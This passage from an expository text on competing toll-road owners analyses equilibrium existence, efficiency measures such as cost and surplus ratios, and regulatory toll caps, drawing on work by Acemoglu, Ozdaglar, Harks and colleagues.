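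The error shows up when one computes firm 2's profit at other tolls, with firm 1's toll fixed at 0.32:

| Firm 2's toll | Firm 2's traffic | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | 1.0 | 0.320 |
| 0.33 | 0.9 | 0.297 |
| 0.36 | 0.8 | 0.288 |
| 0.41 | 0.7 | 0.287 |
| 0.48 | 0.6 | 0.288 |
| 0.57 | 0.5 | 0.285 |

Firm 2's profit has a local maximum at a toll of 0.48, but its highest profit is at 0.32, where it matches firm 1's toll and takes all the traffic. The first few cars cause almost no delay on road 1, which has latency x², so firm 2 loses users very quickly when its toll rises just above firm 1's. As road 1 fills up, further increases drive away fewer users. Firm 2's profit therefore falls, recovers slightly and falls again as its toll rises above 0.32.

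With affine latencies this cannot happen, because a firm that shares the traffic never loses users more slowly as its toll rises.

In the quadratic example no other pair of tolls works either:

1. If firm 2 matches firm 1's toll, it carries everyone and earns t_1. If it instead charges enough to leave a share x of users on road 1, its toll is t_1 + x² and its profit changes by x(x − x² − t_1).
2. The largest value of x − x² is 1/4, at x = 1/2. If t_1 is above 1/4, firm 2's best reply is therefore to match it. Firm 1 then has no traffic and would gain by undercutting.
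3. If t_1 is below 1/4, firm 2's best reply is a higher toll that leaves more than half of the users on road 1. But firm 1's best toll is 2x_1², which is more than 1/2 if x_1 is more than 1/2. This contradicts the assumption that t_1 is below 1/4.
4. If t_1 is exactly 1/4, firm 2 is indifferent between charging 1/4 and 1/2. Firm 1's best replies to these tolls are 1/6 and 1/3, so neither gives an equilibrium.

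Firm 2's best reply jumps from 1/2 down to 1/4 as t_1 passes 1/4, and firm 1's best reply passes through the gap, so there is no equilibrium. If the firms take turns playing best replies, firm 2's toll keeps alternating between about 0.50 and 0.33, and firm 1's between about 0.33 and 0.22. Harks and colleagues note that an equilibrium can also fail to exist if road 2's constant latency is replaced by a_2 x with a_2 below about 0.12.

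### A road with limited capacity

Acemoglu and Ozdaglar give another example without a pure equilibrium. Firm 1's road never congests. Firm 2's road has no delay until its traffic reaches a capacity δ, which is more than 1/2 but less than 1, and beyond that point latency rises very steeply. Users have a reservation value R. No pair of tolls is stable. As on two roads that never congest, equal positive tolls invite undercutting, and firm 1 can raise its toll if it is the cheaper one. Limited capacity rules out the other cases:

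- If both tolls are zero, firm 1 can charge a positive toll and keep the users who do not fit on road 2.
- If firm 2 is cheaper, its road is full and it can raise its toll while losing almost nobody.

Economists have known since Francis Edgeworth that price competition between firms with limited capacity may have no equilibrium in pure strategies. The usual solution is to let firms randomise their prices. Acemoglu and Ozdaglar prove that the toll game always has an equilibrium in mixed strategies if latencies are convex and are zero on an empty link.

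In the limit where road 2 cannot carry more than δ, both firms in this equilibrium draw tolls between (1 − δ)R and R. For any p in this range, firm 1 charges less than p with probability 1 − (1 − δ)R/p, and it charges exactly R with the remaining probability of 1 − δ. Firm 2 charges less than p with probability [1 − (1 − δ)R/p]/δ.

These probabilities make each firm indifferent among its tolls. If firm 1 charges p, it gets all the users when firm 2's toll is higher and 1 − δ of them when firm 2's toll is lower. Its expected traffic is 1 − δ · Pr(firm 2's toll < p), which equals (1 − δ)R/p. Multiplying by p gives an expected profit of (1 − δ)R at every toll. The same calculation for firm 2 gives δ(1 − δ)R. With δ = 0.8 and R = 1, tolls range from 0.2 to 1, and the firms' expected profits are 0.20 and 0.16.

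### How inefficient random tolls can be

In the limited-capacity example, the social optimum puts everyone on road 1, where there is no delay, and surplus is R. Equilibrium gives the same outcome when firm 1 draws the lower toll. If firm 2 draws the lower toll, its road fills to capacity and a queue forms. The queue grows until the delay equals the difference between the tolls, at which point the remaining users stay on road 1. The δ users on road 2 waste their entire toll saving by waiting.

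The worst outcome occurs when firm 1 charges R and firm 2 charges (1 − δ)R. Each user of road 2 then has a delay of δR, total travel time is δ²R, and the surplus ratio is 1 − δ². The ratio is 0.36 when δ = 0.8 and approaches zero as δ approaches 1, so a mixed equilibrium can produce outcomes in which congestion destroys almost all the value of travelling.

Such outcomes become rare as δ approaches 1, and the average is much better. Averaging over all possible draws gives a surplus ratio of

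1 + δ(1 − δ) + (1 − δ) ln(1 − δ).

This is lowest, at about 0.84, when δ is about 0.8. At δ = 0.99 the worst outcome has a ratio of 0.02, but the average is 0.96.

The lowest average is slightly above 5/6, the worst surplus ratio for pure equilibria on links without free-flow times. Acemoglu and Ozdaglar conjecture that 5/6 is also a lower bound for the average in mixed equilibria, but could not prove it. According to a footnote in their paper, a referee's reasoning suggests that the average should not fall below 1/2, but they could not prove this either.

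### A checklist

For affine latencies and firms that each own one link, the following steps either confirm a candidate or show what to try next.

1. Solve the toll rule for the links assumed to be in use. If a link has negative traffic, drop it, recalculate every s_i and solve again.
2. Compare K with the free-flow time of each empty link. If K is higher, the owner of that link can enter profitably.
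3. If a link has negative traffic when included but could enter when left out, set its toll to zero and K to its free-flow time. Then look for tolls at which each active firm's profit slope, x_i − t_i/(a_i + s_i), is at least zero without the marginal link in s_i and at most zero with it.
4. If users have a reservation value, check that K is at most R. If it is higher, try local monopolies, with a toll of (R − b_i)/2 on each link. If their total traffic is more than one, set K = R and use the slope test again, with s_i = 0 on the right.

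If latencies are not affine, one has to make these checks and also compute each firm's profit over the whole range of its tolls, including the toll at which it takes all of a rival's traffic.

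## Measuring the inefficiency against the social optimum

With fixed demand, tolls change total travel time only by changing how traffic divides between the links. The inefficiency of a toll equilibrium therefore depends on how far its division of traffic is from the optimal one. For two affine links, an exact formula shows which pairs have lower total travel time under toll competition and which have higher.

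### Excess travel time on two links

As before, A = a_1 + a_2 is the sum of the slopes and D = b_2 − b_1 is the free-flow advantage of link 1. When link 1 carries x_1 and link 2 carries the rest, total travel time is

C(x_1) = a_1 x_1² + b_1 x_1 + a_2(1 − x_1)² + b_2(1 − x_1).

This is a parabola in x_1 with leading coefficient A. Its lowest point is at x_1* = (2a_2 + D)/(2A), which is the social optimum as long as it lies between 0 and 1. A parabola rises from its lowest point by its leading coefficient times the squared distance, so

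C(x_1) − C(x_1*) = A(x_1 − x_1*)².

Small errors in the division of traffic therefore add very little to total travel time. With latencies x and 3x, the minimum total travel time is 0.75. Putting 1% of the traffic on the wrong link adds 0.0004, and putting 10% there adds 0.04. With more than two links, the excess is Σ a_i(x_i − x_i*)², provided that every link carries traffic at the optimum.

The two-firm formulas for traffic now give the excess in each case:

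- Without tolls, x_1 = (a_2 + D)/A. The gap to the optimum is D/(2A), and the excess travel time is D²/(4A).
- With competing owners, x_1 = (a_1 + 2a_2 + D)/(3A). The gap is (2(a_1 − a_2) − D)/(6A), and the excess is (2(a_1 − a_2) − D)²/(36A).

Without tolls, the excess comes entirely from the difference in free-flow times. If D is zero, the travel time on link i is a_i x_i plus a constant common to both links, and an extra trip adds 2a_i x_i plus the same constant to total travel time. A division that equalises travel times therefore also equalises these additions, so selfish drivers reach the optimum. Under competition, a difference in slopes also matters because it makes the owners' markups unequal. The excess disappears only if D = 2(a_1 − a_2), the condition for equal markups.

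If the slopes are equal, competition clearly helps on this measure. The gap moves to the other side of the optimum and shrinks to a third of its former size. The excess travel time is proportional to the square of the gap, so it falls by eight ninths.

### When competing tolls help

Suppose that D is positive, so link 1 is the faster road when empty, and that both links carry traffic without tolls. Competing tolls reduce total travel time when 2(a_1 − a_2) − D is smaller in absolute value than 3D, which means that

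−D < a_1 − a_2 < 2D.

Without tolls, link 1 carries too much traffic whenever D is positive. Tolls move the traffic two thirds of the way towards an even split, which can fail to help for two reasons. If a_1 − a_2 is more than 2D, link 1 is so narrow that it carries less than half the traffic even when it carries too much, so moving towards an even split adds to the excess. If a_1 − a_2 is less than −D, tolls correctly take traffic off link 1, but they take off so much that its traffic ends up further below the optimum than it was above it without tolls.

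The following pairs of links illustrate the possibilities:

| Latencies of links 1 and 2 | Optimal traffic on link 1 | Traffic on link 1 without tolls | Traffic on link 1 with competing owners | Cost ratio without tolls | Cost ratio with competing owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x and 1 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.667 | 1.333 | 1.037 |
| 2x and x + 2 | 0.667 | 1.000 | 0.667 | 1.200 | 1.000 |
| x and 1/2 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.143 | 1.143 |
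| 3x and x + 1/2 | 0.313 | 0.375 | 0.458 | 1.014 | 1.077 |
| x and 3x + 1/2 | 0.813 | 0.875 | 0.625 | 1.018 | 1.164 |
| x and 3x | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.583 | 1.000 | 1.148 |

Pigou's links, in the top row, are the worst case for selfish routing. Competition removes most of the inefficiency, lowering the cost ratio from 4/3 to 28/27. With latencies x and 3x, selfish routing is already optimal, and competition raises the ratio from 1 to 31/27.

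The pair of latencies x and 1/2 lies exactly on the boundary, since a_1 − a_2 = 2D. Harks and colleagues use it as an example in which tolls do not improve the traffic split. Each link carries half the traffic with or without tolls, while the social optimum puts three quarters on the constant link.

The condition changes if link 2 is empty without tolls. With latencies x and x + b, this happens once b reaches 1. Competing owners still reduce total travel time until b reaches 1.5, but they increase it when b is between 1.5 and 3. Once b reaches 3, link 2 is empty under competition too. The harm is greatest at b = 2.25, where total travel time is 6.25% above the minimum.

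### Why the cost ratio has no upper limit

Without tolls, the cost ratio for affine latencies never exceeds 4/3. Harks and colleagues show that no such limit exists with competing owners. On links with latencies x and a_2 x, the cost ratio is

(a_2² + 7a_2 + 1)/(9a_2), or equivalently 1 + (a_2 − 1)²/(9a_2).

| a_2 | Share of link 2 at the optimum | Share of link 2 with competing owners | Cost ratio |
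|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 33% | 44% | 1.06 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 1.15 |
| 10 | 9% | 36% | 1.90 |
| 100 | 1% | 34% | 11.89 |

Link 2 keeps more than a third of the traffic however large its slope a_2 becomes. If a third of all users take this link, each has a travel time of about a_2/3, and together they add about a_2/9 to the total travel time. The optimal total stays below 1 for every a_2.

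When a_2 is above about 4.8, the cost ratio under competition exceeds 4/3, the highest ratio that selfish routing can produce on any network with affine latencies. Without tolls, selfish routing on these two links would be efficient.

With fixed demand, however, users pay whatever the owners charge. At a_2 = 100, the tolls are 67 and 34, while the average latency at the social optimum is about 0.99. Few real users would accept such tolls, so the next step is to let users choose not to travel.

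### A single owner reaches the optimum

When users have a reservation value R, the surplus ratio replaces the cost ratio as the measure of efficiency. If everyone travels both in equilibrium and at the optimum, the surplus ratio is (R − C)/(R − C*), where C and C* are the total travel times in equilibrium and at the optimum.

On this measure, the best market structure for parallel links is a monopoly. The argument needs only a few steps:

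1. Nobody travels at an effective cost above R, so the toll on a used link is at most R minus its travel time.
2. The monopolist's profit is therefore at most Σ (R − a_i x_i − b_i)x_i, which is the surplus. It can never exceed the surplus at the social optimum.
3. The monopolist can earn exactly that amount. It charges R − a_i x_i − b_i on each link, with x_i at its optimal value, and sets a toll of R on any link that should stay empty. Every used link then has an effective cost of R, and the optimal traffic is a Wardrop equilibrium.

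Maximising profit and maximising surplus are therefore the same problem. Whenever the owner saves its users a minute of delay, it can raise their toll by the value of that minute, so it has as much reason to reduce congestion as a planner would. It also takes the entire surplus, leaving users no better off than if they had not travelled.

For Pigou's links with R = 2, the monopolist charges 1.5 on the link with latency x and 1 on the constant link. The tolls differ by 0.5, as the marginal-cost tolls do, so traffic splits evenly. Profit is 1.25, the highest surplus these links can produce.

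*Flow Control, Routing, and Performance with a For-profit Service Provider* (Acemoglu and Ozdaglar, 2004) proves the result for parallel links in a slightly different setting, where each user sends either all of a fixed amount of data or none. *Efficiency and Braess’ Paradox under Pricing in General Networks* (Huang, Ozdaglar and Acemoglu) extends it to networks of any layout, with a separate price for each path.

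When users must send all of their traffic or none, some tolls have no Wardrop equilibrium. Huang and colleagues describe a single link with latency x/2 and two users, who want to send 1 and 1.5 units and value each unit at 1. With no toll, there is no equilibrium. If both users send, the delay is 1.25 and both would rather not. If only one sends, the delay is below 1 and the other wants to join. But at the monopolist's profit-maximizing toll of 0.5, the smaller user sends and the larger one does not, which is also the social optimum.

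Textbook monopolists are inefficient because they raise the price and drive away buyers who value the good at more than it costs to supply. Here all users have the same reservation value, so the owner can charge them everything they are willing to pay without excluding anyone who ought to travel. When willingness to pay varies, a monopoly markup reduces traffic too much, as Huang and colleagues find for users whose demand responds gradually to price.

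Acemoglu and Ozdaglar prove that replacing a monopolist with two competing owners lowers surplus whenever the effective cost is below R and the owners' markups differ. More competition usually improves the allocation of resources, but here it replaces the monopolist's equal markups with unequal ones.

### The worst case for competing owners

Acemoglu and Ozdaglar show that the surplus ratio in a pure equilibrium is never below 5/6 when an empty link takes no time to travel. If free-flow times can be positive, the bound falls slightly to 2√2 − 2 (about 0.828). Both bounds hold for any number of links and firms and for all convex latencies for which a pure equilibrium exists. They are tight, meaning that some networks reach them exactly.

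The example that reaches 5/6 has R = 1 and latencies 0 and 3x/2. With a_1 = 0, a_2 = 3/2 and D = 0, the two-firm formulas give tolls of 1 and 1/2. Link 1 carries two thirds of the traffic. The other third takes link 2, where the travel time is 1/2, so the effective cost on both links is 1, the reservation value. At the optimum everyone takes link 1 without delay, so surplus is 1. In equilibrium the total delay on link 2 is 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6, which reduces surplus to 5/6.

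Changing the slope of link 2 shows why 3/2 is the worst value:

| Latency of link 2 | Tolls on links 1 and 2 | Traffic on link 2 | Travel time on link 2 | Surplus ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75x | 0.50 and 0.25 | 1/3 | 0.25 | 0.917 |
| 1.5x | 1.00 and 0.50 | 1/3 | 0.50 | 0.833 |
| 3x | 1.00 and 0.50 | 1/6 | 0.50 | 0.917 |
| 6x | 1.00 and 0.50 | 1/12 | 0.50 | 0.958 |

As the slope rises to 3/2, link 2 keeps a third of the traffic and its users lose more and more time. Beyond 3/2, the owner of link 1 would like to raise its toll above 1, but its users would then stay at home. The toll therefore stays at 1, link 2 loses traffic as the slope rises further, and the waste declines. The reservation value thus prevents the toll increases that make the cost ratio unbounded.

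A positive free-flow time on link 2 makes the outcome a little worse. With latencies 0 and √2 x + 3 − 2√2, and again R = 1:

- The slope of link 2 is about 1.414 and its free-flow time about 0.172.
- The tolls are 1 and √2 − 1, or about 0.414.
- Link 1 carries 1/√2 of the traffic, about 70.7%, and link 2 the remaining 29.3%.
- Travel time on link 2 is 2 − √2, or about 0.586, so the effective cost is 1 on both links.

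The users of link 2 waste 0.293 × 0.586, or about 0.172, and surplus is 0.828. Compared with the previous example, fewer users take the slow link, but each of them loses more time. Only differences between free-flow times matter here. A positive free-flow time shared by every link would lower the value of all trips by the same amount, and the 5/6 bound would apply to the remaining value.

### More links do not remove the worst case

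The inefficiency need not fade as the number of firms grows. Acemoglu and Ozdaglar show this by dividing link 2 among many owners. They replace the single link, which has latency 3x/2, with n − 1 separately owned links, each with latency 3(n − 1)x/2. Together these links carry a third of the traffic, each has a travel time of 1/2, and the surplus ratio is 5/6 however large n is.

Link 1 never congests, so the owner of the divided link already charged no markup, and dividing it changes nothing. The distortion comes from the owner of link 1, whose rivals' links congest as easily as before.

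Only competition from a second wide road would restrain that owner's toll. If demand doubles and both original links are duplicated, with a separate owner for each copy, two firms own links without congestion. Bertrand competition then drives their tolls to zero, and the outcome is optimal. More generally, Acemoglu and Ozdaglar note that the surplus ratio approaches 1 when a market's links and demand are both copied many times. The number of competitors is therefore a poor guide to efficiency unless one also knows whether any of them owns a much better road than the rest.

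### How the proof reduces to a small problem

The bounds cover every convex latency function, but Acemoglu and Ozdaglar don't have to search through infinitely many functions to find the worst case, because only the value and slope of each latency at the equilibrium traffic and at the optimal traffic matter. They treat these numbers as free variables, subject to the conditions that an equilibrium, an optimum and a convex function must satisfy. Some combinations may not belong to any actual network, but a lower bound for all combinations is also a lower bound for real networks.

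For two links the steps are as follows.

1. If some users stay at home in equilibrium, the outcome is already optimal when free-flow times are zero. So suppose that everyone travels. One link, say link 1, then carries less traffic than it should, or else there is no inefficiency.
2. The ratio is lowest when nobody has any delay at the optimum. Link 1 then has no delay with its optimal traffic, so it has none with its smaller equilibrium traffic either.
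3. The effective cost can be set equal to R. If it were lower, reducing R to that cost would keep the same tolls and traffic in equilibrium. The same travel time would then be wasted out of a smaller surplus, so the ratio would fall.

With R = 1, what remains is to maximise the wasted time ℓx_2, where ℓ is the travel time on link 2 and g is the slope of its latency at the equilibrium traffic. There are three constraints:

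- g x_2 ≤ 1 − ℓ, because firm 2 charges at least the marginal-cost toll.
- 1 ≤ g(1 − x_2), because firm 1 charges 1, which is at most the toll given by the toll rule.
- ℓ ≤ g x_2, because a convex latency that starts at zero is never above its slope times the traffic.

Adding the constraint on firm 2's toll to the convexity constraint gives ℓ ≤ 1/2. The constraints on the two tolls together give ℓ ≤ (1 − 2x_2)/(1 − x_2). If x_2 is at most 1/3, the waste is at most 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. If x_2 is larger, the waste is at most x_2(1 − 2x_2)/(1 − x_2), which equals 1/6 at x_2 = 1/3 and decreases as x_2 grows. The waste is therefore at most 1/6, and the surplus ratio is at least 5/6.

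With a positive free-flow time, ℓ can exceed g x_2, so the convexity constraint becomes irrelevant and the limit of 1/2 on travel time no longer applies. The expression x_2(1 − 2x_2)/(1 − x_2) has its maximum at x_2 = 1 − 1/√2, where it equals 3 − 2√2. Subtracting this from 1 gives the bound of 2√2 − 2.

With more links, all the links except link 1 can be treated as a single link with their combined slope, and the same calculation applies. In both cases the worst latencies are affine. A latency that curves upwards has a higher slope for the same travel time, so firm 2 attracts less traffic and the waste is smaller.

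### Reconciling the two measures

Under toll competition, the cost ratio can be unbounded even though the surplus ratio is at least 0.828, as the links with latencies x and 100x illustrate. With fixed demand, the tolls are 67 and 34 and the effective cost is about 67.7. Total travel time is 11.77, compared with 0.99 at the optimum, so the cost ratio is about 11.9.

Users will pay these tolls only if their reservation value R is at least 67.7. At R = 67.7, the maximum surplus is about 66.7 and the equilibrium surplus is about 55.9, a ratio of 0.838. The excess travel time is 10.8 in both calculations, which is eleven times the minimum travel time but only 16% of the maximum surplus.

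A reservation value this high is hard to imagine on an ordinary road. If the average trip at the optimum took 20 minutes, users would have to accept a toll and delay together equivalent to nearly 23 hours of travel. With R = 10, the equilibrium changes. For example, the owners can charge 9.05 and 5, and the narrow link then carries 5% of the traffic instead of 34%. The cost ratio drops to 1.16, and the surplus ratio is 0.98.

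These links are almost the worst case for surplus. In a unit of time 66.7 times as long, the latencies are 0.015x and 1.5x, and the reservation value of 67.7 becomes about 1.015. As the slope of the narrow link grows and R stays equal to the effective cost, the surplus ratio approaches 5/6 while the cost ratio grows without limit. In the exact 5/6 example, travel time at the optimum is zero, so the cost ratio is infinite.

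The choice of measure reverses the comparison between competing tolls and no tolls. Selfish routing without tolls has a guarantee of 4/3 on the cost measure, where competition has none, but only competition has a guarantee on the surplus measure, which is 0.828. Suppose two roads each have latency 2x and R = 1. Without tolls, everyone travels, every trip takes 1, and surplus is zero. Competing owners each charge 1/2, so half the users stay home and surplus reaches its maximum of 1/4.

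The cost ratio suits trips that people must make, such as a commute with no alternative, provided that something other than users' willingness to pay limits the tolls. The surplus ratio accounts for trips that are not worth making, but it depends heavily on the reservation value, which is hard to observe.

### Efficiency and what users pay

Since both measures leave out tolls, an efficient outcome can be a very bad one for users. On Pigou's links with R = 2, the surplus divides as follows:

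| | Surplus | Toll revenue | Net benefit to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tolls | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Marginal-cost tolls | 1.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Competing owners | 1.22 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| One owner of both links | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0 |

Measured by surplus, having no tolls is the worst of the four arrangements, yet none of the others leaves users better off.

Tolls never benefit users of parallel links who do not share the revenue. If everyone travels whether or not there are tolls, and the set of used links stays the same, tolls raise the common effective cost by a weighted average of the tolls on those links. The owners therefore capture the value of any saving in travel time through tolls. On two identical roads with latency ax, for example, competition leaves travel times unchanged but triples users' effective cost.

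A merger can likewise improve efficiency but hurt users. In the earlier example with fixed demand and latencies x, 3x and 3x, competition leaves too few users on the wide link. If the owners of the two narrow links merge, they raise their tolls from 0.95 to 1.17, while the owner of the wide link raises its toll only from 1.23 to 1.33. Because the tolls are closer together, some users return to the wide link, and total travel time falls from 0.630 to 0.611, near the minimum of 0.600. But users' effective cost rises from 1.72 to 1.87.

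In their 2004 paper, Acemoglu and Ozdaglar expected that several competing owners would, under some conditions, reach the social optimum and leave the surplus with users. Their later results only partly confirm this. Competing owners usually miss the optimum, and users keep some of the surplus only when their reservation value is above the effective cost that competition produces. In both worst-case examples, the reservation value equals the effective cost, so users gain nothing from having two owners instead of one, and about a sixth of the surplus is lost.

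## Choosing a toll cap

When competing owners charge very different tolls, drivers crowd onto the cheaper road, which can increase total travel time. A regulator can narrow the gap by capping tolls. Harks and colleagues mention one attempt in the United States. After the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey raised its tolls sharply in 2012, a bill in Congress would have let the Secretary of Transportation regulate tolls on every bridge on federally aided highways.

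A uniform cap applies the same limit c to every firm. The regulator first announces c, then the firms set tolls between zero and c, and then the users choose their links. The regulator wants the lowest total travel time and foresees how the firms and users will respond. If a cap allows several equilibria, the regulator assumes the one with the highest total travel time. If a cap allows none, the regulator treats the total travel time as infinite. Demand is again fixed at one unit. Unless stated otherwise, latencies are affine and every link carries traffic when there are no tolls.

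### The equilibrium under a cap

A firm's profit rises with its toll up to a single peak. If the peak lies above the cap, the firm charges exactly c. The toll rule therefore becomes

t_i = min{(a_i + s_i)x_i, c},

where x_i is the traffic in the capped equilibrium and s_i is still the combined slope of the rivals' links. An equilibrium exists for every cap, since the existence proof for affine latencies already allowed for a ceiling on tolls. It is also unique, because under the new rule a firm with more traffic still never charges less.

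Lowering the cap has no effect until it reaches the highest toll. Below that, the highest toll falls with the cap. The other firms cut their tolls too, but by less, so drivers move to the link whose toll was highest. Once the cap is low enough, every firm charges the cap, and traffic divides as it would without tolls. Lowering the cap thus moves traffic continuously from the competitive pattern to the untolled one, and the regulator can choose the cap that gives the best pattern in that range.

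### Finding the best cap

Harks and colleagues turn this into an algorithm:

1. Compute the uncapped equilibrium. Its highest toll is the first breakpoint, and caps above it have no effect.
2. Just below the breakpoint, set the toll of every firm that has reached the cap to c and let the others follow the uncapped toll rule. The conditions are a_i x_i + b_i + c = K for the capped firms, (2a_i + s_i)x_i + b_i = K for the others, and Σ x_i = 1. Their solution is linear in c.
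3. Lower c until another firm's toll equals it. This is the next breakpoint.
4. Between two breakpoints, total travel time is a quadratic function of c. Its minimum is either at one of the ends or where the derivative is zero.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until every firm charges the cap, then keep the best of the caps found.

A firm that has reached the cap stays there as c falls further. When c falls slightly, K falls by no more than c does, so capped links don't lose traffic. A capped firm's preferred toll, (a_i + s_i)x_i, therefore does not fall, while the cap does. So there are at most n breakpoints, and the computing time grows only polynomially with the number of firms.

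Harks and colleagues illustrate the algorithm with latencies x and x + 1/2. The uncapped tolls are 7/6 and 5/6, so the first breakpoint is 7/6. Below it, firm 1 charges c and firm 2 charges 2x_2. Equal effective costs require x_1 + c = 3x_2 + 1/2, which gives x_2 = (2c + 1)/8. Firm 2's toll is then (2c + 1)/4, and it equals c at the second breakpoint, c = 1/2. Between the two breakpoints, total travel time is

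(4c² − 8c + 27)/32.

This is lowest at c = 1, where it equals 23/32, the social optimum. (The paper prints the middle term as −9c, but that would put the minimum at 9/8 instead of the paper's own answer of 1.)

| Cap | Tolls | Traffic on link 1 | Total travel time | Effective cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7/6 or more | 1.167 and 0.833 | 0.583 | 0.7222 | 1.750 |
| 1 | 1.000 and 0.750 | 0.625 | 0.7188 | 1.625 |
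| 3/4 | 0.750 and 0.625 | 0.688 | 0.7266 | 1.438 |
| 1/2 | 0.500 and 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.7500 | 1.250 |
| 0 | 0 and 0 | 0.750 | 0.7500 | 0.750 |

The gain in travel time is small here because competition was already close to the optimum. Users care more about their effective cost, shown in the last column. It keeps falling as the cap falls, so a regulator who considered only users would set the cap at zero and leave the owners with no revenue.

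### Three links and one cap

With two links, traffic is optimal as soon as the difference between the two tolls is right. With three links, two differences have to be right at once, and a single cap can usually fix only one of them. For latencies x, x + 1/4 and x + 1/2, the uncapped tolls are 0.65, 0.50 and 0.35, and the algorithm gives:

| Range of caps | Firms at the cap | Best cap in the range | Total travel time |
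|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 and above | None | Any | 0.5533 |
| 0.425 to 0.65 | 1 | 0.594 | 0.5524 |
| 0.125 to 0.425 | 1 and 2 | 0.425 | 0.5608 |
| 0.125 and below | All | Any | 0.5833 |

The best cap is about 0.594. It puts the optimal amount of traffic on the first link, slightly too little on the second and slightly too much on the third. Total travel time is 0.06% above the minimum of 0.5521, compared with 0.23% without a cap.

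### Which pairs of links need a cap

For two links, the earlier formulas give the best cap directly. Let link 1 be the faster road when empty, so that D = b_2 − b_1 is positive. Without tolls it carries too much traffic. If uncapped competition leaves it with too little, the optimum lies between the two patterns and some cap reaches it. At the optimum firm 1's toll has to exceed firm 2's by D/2. Firm 2's own rule gives it a toll of a_1 − D/2 there, so firm 1 has to charge a_1. The best cap is therefore the slope of the faster road, whatever the latency of the other. The three cases are:

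- If a_1 − a_2 is at most D/2, a cap of a_1 gives the optimum.
- If a_1 − a_2 is between D/2 and 2D, link 1 carries too much traffic in both patterns but less of it under competition, so it is best not to impose a cap.
- If a_1 − a_2 is more than 2D, link 1 again carries too much in both patterns, but competition makes things worse. The best cap is one low enough for both firms to charge it.

If D is zero, the untolled pattern is already optimal, and any cap that both firms charge restores it. The following pairs cover all of these possibilities:

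| Latencies | Cost ratio without tolls | Cost ratio with uncapped tolls | Best cap | Cost ratio at the best cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x and 100x | 1.000 | 11.89 | 1 or less | 1.000 |
| x and 2x + 1 | 1.091 | 1.091 | 1 | 1.000 |
| x and 1 | 1.333 | 1.037 | None needed | 1.037 |
| x and 1/2 | 1.143 | 1.143 | Makes no difference | 1.143 |
| 3x and x + 1/2 | 1.014 | 1.077 | 1.5 or less | 1.014 |

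A toll cap helps most where unregulated competition is most inefficient. With latencies x and 100x, a cap of 1 removes all the inefficiency. With latencies x and 2x + 1, free roads and unregulated competition are equally inefficient, but an intermediate cap achieves the optimum.

### The guarantee of 8/7

Harks and colleagues prove that for two firms with affine latencies, total travel time at the best cap is at most 8/7 of the optimum, about 14% above it. Without a cap, the ratio can be arbitrarily large. In the following outline of the proof, C is the total travel time in the pattern under consideration and C* is the minimum possible total travel time.

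1. If one of the two patterns, untolled and competitive, has too much traffic on a link and the other has too little, some cap reaches the optimum. Otherwise, call the link that has too much traffic in both patterns link 1, and let x_1* be its optimal traffic.
2. Suppose that link 1 carries at most half the traffic under competition. Tolls move traffic towards an even split, so it also carries at most half without tolls. In the proof of the 4/3 bound, the extra travel time on a link was at most a_i x_i²/4. Here only link 1 contributes, because link 2 has too little traffic. Every untolled trip takes time C, so a_1 x_1 is at most C. Since x_1 is at most 1/2, the extra time is at most C/8.
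3. Suppose instead that link 1 carries at least half the traffic under competition. Its toll is then the higher one and keeps some drivers away. Taking this into account limits the extra time in the competitive pattern to a_1(x_1 − x_1*)(x_1* + 1 − 2x_1). The two brackets add up to 1 − x_1, so their product is at most (1 − x_1)²/4, which is at most x_1/8 when x_1 is at least 1/2. The link with the higher toll has the lower latency, so a_1 x_1 is again at most C, and the extra time is at most C/8.
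4. In both cases C ≤ C* + C/8, and so C ≤ (8/7)C*.

Two links with latencies x and 1/2 show that the bound cannot be lower. Without a cap, both firms charge a toll of 1/2, so a cap either has no effect or lowers both tolls equally. Traffic therefore splits evenly under every cap, and total travel time stays at 8/7 of the minimum.

Harks and colleagues note that a regulator who only picks the better of free roads and uncapped tolls also stays within 8/7 on two links. Intermediate caps help on some networks, such as the one with latencies x and 2x + 1, but do not improve the worst case.

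For more than two firms, the bound of 8/7 is only a conjecture, since nobody has ruled out a worse example. The bound cannot be smaller, because the same failure occurs with n − 1 links of latency x and one link of constant latency 1/(2(n − 1)). All the uncapped tolls are equal in this example, and the constant link carries half the traffic under every cap instead of the optimal three quarters.

The algorithm also requires every link to carry traffic when there are no tolls. Otherwise the uncapped game can have many equilibria, which leaves the algorithm without a single starting point. A cap may still be useful in such a game. In the limit-pricing example with latencies x, x and x/2 + 6/5, the tolls of the two active firms add up to 7/5 but need not be equal. A cap of 0.7 makes them equal, which splits the traffic evenly between the first two links and gives the optimum.

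### Caps on curved latencies

For latencies that curve upwards, Harks and colleagues prove a weaker bound of 2 for two firms, as long as an equilibrium exists under every cap. For polynomials, the bound depends on the degree and is about 1.24 for quadratic latencies and 1.31 for cubic ones.

The existence condition is essential. Harks and colleagues consider one link with latency x^d and another with constant latency ((d − 1)/d)^d, where d is at least 3. An equilibrium exists only if the cap is at most ((d − 1)/d)^(d−1), and both firms then charge the cap. Caps high enough to let the tolls differ usefully also make the firms' best replies jump, so a regulator who wants a predictable outcome can do no better than the untolled pattern. The cost ratio is about 1.5 for d = 3, 2.8 for d = 10 and 15.6 for d = 100, and grows without limit as d increases.

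### A separate cap for each link

A regulator that can set a different cap for each link avoids all of these difficulties. Correa and colleagues propose capping each link's toll at its marginal-cost toll under optimal traffic. They prove that charging exactly the caps is then the only equilibrium, and that the resulting traffic is optimal. The result holds on any network and for all convex, strictly increasing latencies, as long as each link has its own owner. No group of owners can all gain by deviating from this equilibrium together.

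The proof of uniqueness uses the fact that an owner who is free to choose never charges less than the marginal-cost toll. Suppose that in some equilibrium a few owners charged less than their caps. On parallel links with affine latencies, each of them would have

a_i x_i ≤ t_i < a_i x_i*,

and so less than the optimal traffic x_i*. But if tolls fall on some links and stay the same on the rest, at least one of the cheaper links must keep its traffic or gain some. The two statements contradict each other. In effect the caps remove the markups.

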